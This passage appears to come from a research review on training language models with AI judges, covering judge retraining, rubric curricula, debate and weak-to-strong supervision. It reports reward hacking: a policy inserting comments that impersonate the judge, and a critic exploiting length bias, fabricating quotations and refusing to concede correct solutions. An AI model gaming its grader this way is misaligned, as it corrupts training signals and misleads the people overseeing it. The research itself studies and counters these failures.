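Retraining the judge depends on having a source other than the old judge that can label the new responses correctly. *VeriFine* relies on human annotations for these labels. DeepSeekMath-V2's grader trained on labels from its own repeated checks, so any error it never detected could remain in the training data. *EvoRubrics* needed a trusted rubric to keep its criteria from drifting.

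The best controlled test is still Li, Wu and Liu's experiment, in which a repaired judge prevented collapse. Gupta and Joshi add that when the researchers searched the repaired judges for new weaknesses, they found strings with false-positive rates of 8.75% to 31%, so one round of retraining isn't enough.

### Letting the starting policy judge its successor

In Rubric Curriculum RL, the grader is one that the policy should outgrow. Motwani and colleagues use a frozen copy of the policy from before training, and rely on the generation-verification gap to keep it useful. To measure the gap in short fiction, they had a model write $N$ stories for a prompt, compare every pair and choose the story that won most often. The gap is

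$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\text{story chosen from }N)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\text{one story})\big]$$

where $Q$ is the quality according to GPT-5.2. The gap was positive with only two stories, grew as $N$ increased, and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

During training, the judge compares the responses in a group two at a time on one criterion, such as whether the plot holds together. A response's score on that criterion is the share of the other responses it beats. The curriculum starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion counts for half of the reward and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so with five criteria the newest has a weight of 1/2 and the others have 1/8 each.

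The researchers chose the interval after training policies on a single criterion each. Each policy's score on its criterion kept improving, but the stories' overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell. Adding a criterion at that point gives the policy something new to learn just as further training on the old one starts to lower that quality.

The table compares versions of the method on Qwen3-4B. The fiction column shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's.

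| Reward | Fiction win rate | Improvement on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, single scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Whole rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | – |
| Growing rubric, single scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Growing rubric, comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Comparisons accounted for most of the improvement in fiction, while the growing rubric accounted for most of it in medicine. Motwani and colleagues think this is because medical criteria are more factual, so a judge can score them without a comparison. The growing rubric's benefit in fiction is less certain than it appears from the table, because the version that used comparisons without it scored slightly higher on another writing benchmark.

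Three professional annotators also chose the trained model's story in 70.5% of comparisons. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories 59.2% of the time, but gave them a rubric score of 40.0, compared with 40.8 for the untrained model's. The trained model won 40.0% of comparisons with the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, up from 12.1%. So a judge helped train a policy that writes considerably better than the judge can.

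This works only if the starting model can still rank responses that are better than anything it would write. Readers of fiction routinely do this, and the human results suggest that the model could too. There is less reason to expect it in mathematics, where Zhou and colleagues found that stronger solvers make mistakes that are harder to spot. The method also needs a lot of judging, because a group of eight responses contains 28 pairs, and comparing each pair on 13 criteria takes at least 364 comparisons per prompt.

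### Debate

Debate uses the policy's growing ability to help the judge. One copy of the policy writes a solution, another copy criticises it, and a weaker judge reads both. This is meant to make wrong solutions earn less reward as the critic gets better at exposing them. It works only if a judge who couldn't find an error alone can recognise it once the critic points it out.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) is the best test so far. The researchers trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite model as a frozen judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic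 received 0.25. The researchers had reference answers but used them only to measure the true reward.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy eventually fell. The policy learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its responses contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became steadily less correlated with correctness. These results come close to the measurement that Gupta and Joshi found missing, but they don't distinguish the policy's tricks from mistakes that had become harder to find.

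With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% with an answer matcher, so debate recovered $2.1/4.7\approx45\%$ of the gap between them. The two-point gain is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more, because without reference answers the trainer wouldn't know when to stop training.

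In early experiments, the critic also cheated by writing longer and longer criticisms, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting criticisms to between 50 and 150 words, though the limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. They think debate training without such limits leads to hacking the judge by default. The critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions, but its reward came only from votes against the solution, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

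They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to 50 words. The critic then made up quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts and the policy's accuracy, but it made no difference with the stronger judge.

Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the policy to write numbered steps lowered accuracy, and showing the judge two solutions at a time instead of one led to faster hacking. Comparisons did help Motwani and colleagues with fiction, perhaps because a judge should reward good style in a story but not in a mathematical solution.

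Training a model only to write persuasive, truthful criticism was also difficult. A critic learned to classify solutions correctly when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but it improved slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. It could tell which solutions were wrong, but the judge was hard to persuade.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked more closely at when a critic helps a judge, without training any policy. It paired five strong models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and wrong answers, and had no effect in the other two. In those three pairings, false positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points and false negatives stayed about the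 same, which would raise $J$ by 0.07 to 0.10.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often when given a criticism. This rule is plausible but not established, since only five pairings were tested. A trainer can test both conditions beforehand on a few hundred problems with known answers. In these tests, further replies after the first criticism made no difference.

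Kenton and colleagues used a task with definite answers and instructed the judge to decide whether the final answer was right. They warn that persuasive arguments may be much harder to separate from sound ones when experts disagree about the conclusion. No comparable experiment has tested debate training on such a task.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Weak-to-strong supervision uses a supervisor that is worse than the model it trains. In the standard set-up, as *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes it for reward models, a weak model first learns from correct labels and then labels new data for a stronger model. Researchers compare the strong model with a copy trained on correct labels. The strong model often outperforms its supervisor, but *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) notes that it typically recovers only part of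 the gap between the supervisor and that copy.

A strong model can surpass its supervisor if it learns what the labels have in common and ignores the mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites a theoretical result that this happens when the strong model can't fit the weak model's mistakes. Reinforcement learning makes that condition harder to meet, because the policy can learn to reproduce any false positive it can exploit. It can also keep searching for new grader mistakes throughout training, whereas a fixed set of labels contains a limited number.

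One way round this is to copy the direction in which training moved a small model, and not its answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes a small model from before and after reinforcement learning and uses the difference to reward a larger one. Up to a constant factor, the reward for token $y_t$ is

$$r_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

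A token's reward is $\log 2\approx0.69$ if training raised the small model's probability for it from 0.2 to 0.4, and −0.69 if training lowered the probability from 0.4 to 0.2. This reward improved larger models that were already better than the trained small model. Imitating the small model's answers would be unlikely to do that.

The method assumes that whatever helped the small model will also help the large one. The small model still needs its own reward, so the method mainly saves computation on tasks that someone can already grade. If the small model learned to hack its grader, the difference would also reward the hack.

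How much a policy gains from weak supervision may depend more on its earlier training than on the supervision. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested several model families with scarce data, noisy rewards and rewards from the model itself. Models failed to generalise when their written reasoning didn't support their answers, even if their responses remained varied. Fixing this required fine-tuning on explicit reasoning before reinforcement learning. The paper recommends this fine-tuning, rather than longer training, when the reward has levelled off and performance on other tasks isn't improving.

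### The limits of expert review

Most of these methods need people at some point to label responses for a new judge, supply the answers that show whether a critic helps, or notice that two judges have been fooled in the same way. People's errors overlap less than the judges' errors do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to four to six independent votes.

But people grade too slowly to keep up with a training run. Motwani and colleagues' three annotators made 1,500 overall judgments in total. Ranking a group of eight stories takes 28 comparisons, so with the same effort they could have graded about 54 groups on one criterion, while the run lasted over 1,000 steps. All three annotators agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons, so even these judgments were often debatable.

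Elasky and colleagues point out that trainers usually collect human labels before training, so as the policy changes, more of the labels describe responses it no longer writes. Collecting labels during training would keep them current, but the hardware would sit idle while people worked. This delay grows as the policy improves. DeepSeek-AI found that as its model's errors became subtler, experts took longer to mark them. Few people are qualified to mark proofs at the edge of current mathematics.

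Experts are therefore more useful grading a small set of difficult cases than assigning individual rewards. The set should include recent responses that the judge scored highly, especially on problems the judge can't solve, and the trainer needs to replace them as the policy improves. A few hundred careful verdicts can show whether the judge still tells the policy's good responses from its bad ones, though they won't train the policy directly.
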